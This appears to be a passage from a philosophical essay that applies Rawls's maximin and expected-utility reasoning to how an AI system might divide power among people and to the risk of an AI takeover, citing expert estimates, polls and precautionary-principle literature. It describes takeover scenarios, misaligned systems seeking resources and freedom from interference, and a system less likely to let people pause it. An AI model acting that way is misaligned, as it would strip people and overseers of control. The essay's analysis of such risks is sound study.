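The lowest score is zero in all three rows, so a system that looked only at the least powerful person would rank them equally. If the population included someone in a permanent coma, who can make no choices whatever happens, such a system would have no reason to prevent a takeover. Averaging is also flawed because it ranks concentration above the other two outcomes whenever the person in control has more than 24 bits.

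The lexicographical version of maximin ranks the three outcomes sensibly, with a takeover worst and one person left behind best. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the same ranking, even with ξ as low as 0.1, so a mild priority for the less powerful is enough to make an AI system treat a takeover as the worst outcome.

People have reason to worry about AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the distribution of power. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries, which is mostly a fear of being left behind. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in late 2025 put the centralization of power among the five most severe harms they expected from AI in the next five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*,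 23.5 per cent of them named it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

Policies B and C both help the person left behind. They protect against concentration of power only if the people in control cannot rewrite the system's objective, so the guarantee has to come from outside the system, for instance from courts. No rule for dividing power among people has any effect after an AI takeover, so the only useful safeguard is one that makes a takeover less likely.

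### What the experts estimate

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI systems on human feedback, said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he called this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow it down.

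A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the present pace. If he is right, the extremely powerful AI that Bales thought speculative in 2024 may be close. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

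Other estimates vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) analyses a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

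Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Their answers were much closer together than the researchers', with a median of 10 per cent. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement adds little to the human estimates.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Some cover one year and others the rest of the century, and "existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but "catastrophic" in that survey meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of a permanent loss of control.

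### Whether disagreement means having no probabilities

Rawls thought maximin made more sense when the chooser had no reliable probabilities. No AI takeover has happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate its probability. Estimates differ by a factor of 170, which is a good reason to distrust any one of them.

Still, this uncertainty differs from the kind Rawls described. The veil hides from each person what her place in society will be. A takeover would put everyone in the same place, so its probability doesn't depend on who the chooser turns out to be. She is uncertain about it because she lacks a good forecast, and lifting the veil would not give her one.

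She can also use the range of estimates without picking one. If the same policy does best at both 0.12 and 70 per cent, the disagreement doesn't affect her choice. If the best policy changes somewhere between them, she can focus on whether the risk is above or below that point. A chooser who dislikes unknown odds might use the highest credible estimate, but that would still be something like 50 or 70 per cent. Maximin treats the worst outcome as if it were certain, though very few of the experts think it is.

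### What there is to gain

Maximin also suits a chooser who cares very little about gains above the minimum it guarantees. This condition fits AI badly if the gains include new medicines and scientific discoveries. Many people expect large benefits from AI, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries. Behind the veil, a person who might turn out to have an untreatable illness would care a great deal about a cure, whether or not she was also the least powerful person in society.

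A defender of maximin could answer that a satisfactory minimum should include cures. That may be right, but the minimum would then depend on developing AI that can find them, and developing that AI creates the risk. Rawls also assumed that the cautious choice secures a satisfactory minimum. If an AI system that follows Policy C, or someone else's system, could still take over, Policy C does not guarantee anyone two bits.

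### What nobody could accept

Rawls's remaining condition, that the rejected options have outcomes people could hardly accept, fits a takeover better than anything in his own examples. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. He says that even if they survived, a takeover would end human self-determination. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano described the danger as a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

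A person who has no choices under Policy A can hope that other people will change the policy, but nobody could reverse an AI takeover. A takeover would therefore have the finality that Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment requires, and that few political decisions have.

Relative disempowerment is harder to judge. Some people might accept a prosperous life in a world run by AI systems, if the systems treated them well, and others would find it humiliating. Bales sets aside whether every form of disempowerment is undesirable, and mentions that a cruel dictator's loss of control is very different from a democracy's.

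Polls suggest that most people would regard losing control to AI as very serious. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

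But most people did not want to stop developing AI. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four views about the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for stopping depends on the question, though. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe.

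Someone who judged only by the worst outcome, and thought stopping would prevent it, would choose to stop. Slowing down gives up some of the benefits to reduce the risk, which is closer to expected-utility reasoning. We can't infer from these polls how people would divide power among themselves, because the respondents weren't asked to and already knew their place in society.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI systems doing so. The majority's fear is closer to a concentration of power than to an AI takeover, and a guaranteed minimum of control can offer at least some protection against concentrated power.

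### An enemy who assigns the places

Rawls compared the parties' choice to that of someone whose enemy will assign her place in society. But he said the parties may not assume that such an enemy exists, because they should not reason from false premises. The veil of ignorance is consistent with this rule because it withholds information without giving them false beliefs. If a hostile AI system really were going to assign everyone's place, the premise would be true, and Rawls's reason for forbidding it would not apply.

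Only an unusual sort of AI system would assign people their places as Rawls's enemy does. After a takeover of the kind Christiano describes, the system could discard Policies A, B and C, leaving no places to assign under them. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, is also not usually an enemy in Rawls's sense, because an enemy wants the chooser to do badly. The systems that worry Bales seek resources, labour or freedom from interference, and would harm people whenever that helped them get these things. That could leave many people badly off, but it gives the system no reason to look for the worst position for each of them.

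If a hostile assignment is possible but not certain, the parties can give it a probability, h. Suppose an enemy would put the chooser in the first person's place, and otherwise she is equally likely to be any of the four people. Her chance of being the first person is then h + (1 − h)/4. If each bit is worth the same to her, she should choose Policy A when h is below 1/3, Policy B when h is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Policy C only when h is above 2/3.

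Rawls's remark has more force against a hostile system that people can partly restrain. Suppose courts or technical safeguards can force the system to leave everyone a certain number of bits, and it takes everything else. Everyone then ends up with exactly that minimum, so people would want the highest minimum they could enforce.

This is a good argument for a high floor, one that comes close to maximizing the minimum. But it concerns a limit that people impose on the system from outside. It doesn't support giving the system the objective of raising the lowest score, because a hostile system would not pursue that objective.

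People could be the enemy in a more literal sense. If one political faction controlled the AI systems that allocated jobs, housing and permits, it might well care which places its opponents got. Anyone who thinks this is likely has a strong reason to want enforceable guarantees, and some reason to want them set high.

### When the risk of takeover changes the choice

Suppose a takeover would leave everyone with 0 bits and is equally likely under all three policies. If its probability is r, the expected number of bits is 6(1 − r) under A, 5.5(1 − r) under B and 3.5(1 − r) under C. The risk reduces all three by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change, even if r is 99 per cent. Maximin ranks the policies equally, because the worst outcome under each is zero. The lexicographical version breaks the tie by comparing the outcomes without a takeover, so it favours C, as it would if there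 were no risk of takeover.

Fear of a takeover therefore changes the choice only if the policy changes the risk. Suppose C removes the risk completely and A does not. C then has the higher expectation if 6(1 − r) is less than 3.5, or r is above 5/12 (about 42 per cent). If B carries the risk instead, C has the higher expectation when r is above 4/11 (about 36 per cent). The table applies some of the estimates to this comparison.

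| Estimate of the risk | r | A with the risk | B with the risk | C without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters, by 2100 | 0.12% | 5.99 | 5.49 | 3.5 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 5.70 | 5.23 | 3.5 |
| Christiano, next year | about 10% | 5.40 | 4.95 | 3.5 |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 5.03 | 4.61 | 3.5 |
| Concerned experts, by 2100 | 20% | 4.80 | 4.40 | 3.5 |
| Christiano, three years at full speed | about 50% | 3.00 | 2.75 | 3.5 |

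C is the best choice only in the coin-flip case, even though the comparison favours C as much as possible. If a guaranteed minimum removed the risk, B would beat a risky A once r exceeded 1/12, or about 8 per cent. So a 10 per cent risk could justify moving from A to B, if that move made people safe, but not moving from B to C.

The thresholds are lower if extra power is worth less to people who already have a lot. If its value grows with the square root of the number of bits, C without the risk is better than B with the risk once r is above about 17 per cent. That is close to the researchers' mean estimate, so someone who accepted their estimate would have to take C seriously.

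However, it is hard to see why C would be so much safer than B. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people only as long as the institutions depend on them, so spreading power widely might help. But C could easily be riskier than B, because a system that keeps moving options from one person to another needs a great deal of authority over everyone. In the one-person model, a stronger priority for low power also made the system less likely to let people pause it.

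The dangers that Christiano emphasizes have little to do with how an AI system divides power among its users. He worries that developers are improving their systems too fast and that security is too weak to stop an adversary from stealing them. Developers can reduce those dangers under any of the three policies. Suppose they could make Policy B safe by working more slowly, and that the delay cost the three better-off people one bit each. The four people would then have 1, 6, 6 and 6 bits, an average of 4.75. That average is higher than B's at full speed when the risk is above about 14 per cent, and higher than that of a completely safe C at any level of risk.

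### Precaution without maximin

Some writers have defended maximin as a rule for regulating dangerous technologies rather than as a principle of justice. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner uses Rawls's three conditions to say when precaution is reasonable. He adds that the threats must be realistic, since it is possible to imagine a disaster following from any choice. His main example is climate change.

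Based on the estimates above, an AI takeover is realistic enough to meet Gardiner's test, and it also meets the condition that the outcome be unacceptable. But Gardiner keeps Rawls's requirement that people care little about what they give up, which AI meets least well. His principle would apply more easily to a particular risky step with modest benefits, such as releasing a new model a month earlier, than to AI as a whole.

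The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical. In *Maximin* (2020), he argues that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators because it is likely to make people worse off. When the worst case is terrible and reasonably likely, or so terrible that even a small chance of it matters, he says ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies avoiding it. He thinks maximin adds something only when regulators can't assign probabilities, or when extreme outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones. Even then, he is wary of using it if it means giving up very large gains, and he points out that new technologies may offer miracles as well as disasters.

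Expected utility can give a takeover enormous weight. In the calculations so far, a takeover counted as no worse than having no choices, but many people would think extinction or permanent subjection far worse. Suppose a takeover counts as L bits below zero. Then C without the risk beats B with it when r is greater than 2/(5.5 + L). At a risk of 10 per cent, C wins if L is more than 14.5, and at 1 per cent, if L is more than 194.5. Someone who thinks a takeover is that bad can prefer the safe policy on expected utility alone, whichever policy turns out to be safe.

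Maximin also gives unclear advice about whether to build powerful AI at all. If one country gives it up, the worst case is that another builds it carelessly and loses control, so everyone still ends up with nothing. Giving it up might also mean missing a treatment or a defence against another catastrophe. If the worst outcome is the same either way, people have to ask how likely it is under each option.

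Christiano argues that developers should stop improving their training algorithms now and wait until their security is good enough, because a later pause would give an adversary the chance to steal the technology and race ahead. He is comparing the chances of disaster under an immediate pause and a later one, so his concern doesn't depend on maximin.

Regulators often limit the chance of a disaster instead of trying to make the worst outcome as good as possible. IDM reports that under many frameworks for governing risk, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" and would normally trigger compulsory safeguards. Such a limit resembles a guaranteed minimum because people can pursue other aims as long as they stay within it.

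Any guaranteed minimum of power needs a limit on the chance of falling below it, because no policy can reduce that chance to zero. A designer could require, for example, that nobody's chance of losing her basic options exceed one in a thousand over ten years. The risk of an AI takeover counts toward everyone's chance. If Christiano's estimate for the next year is even roughly right, no AI policy now meets that limit, however the system divides power among the people it serves.
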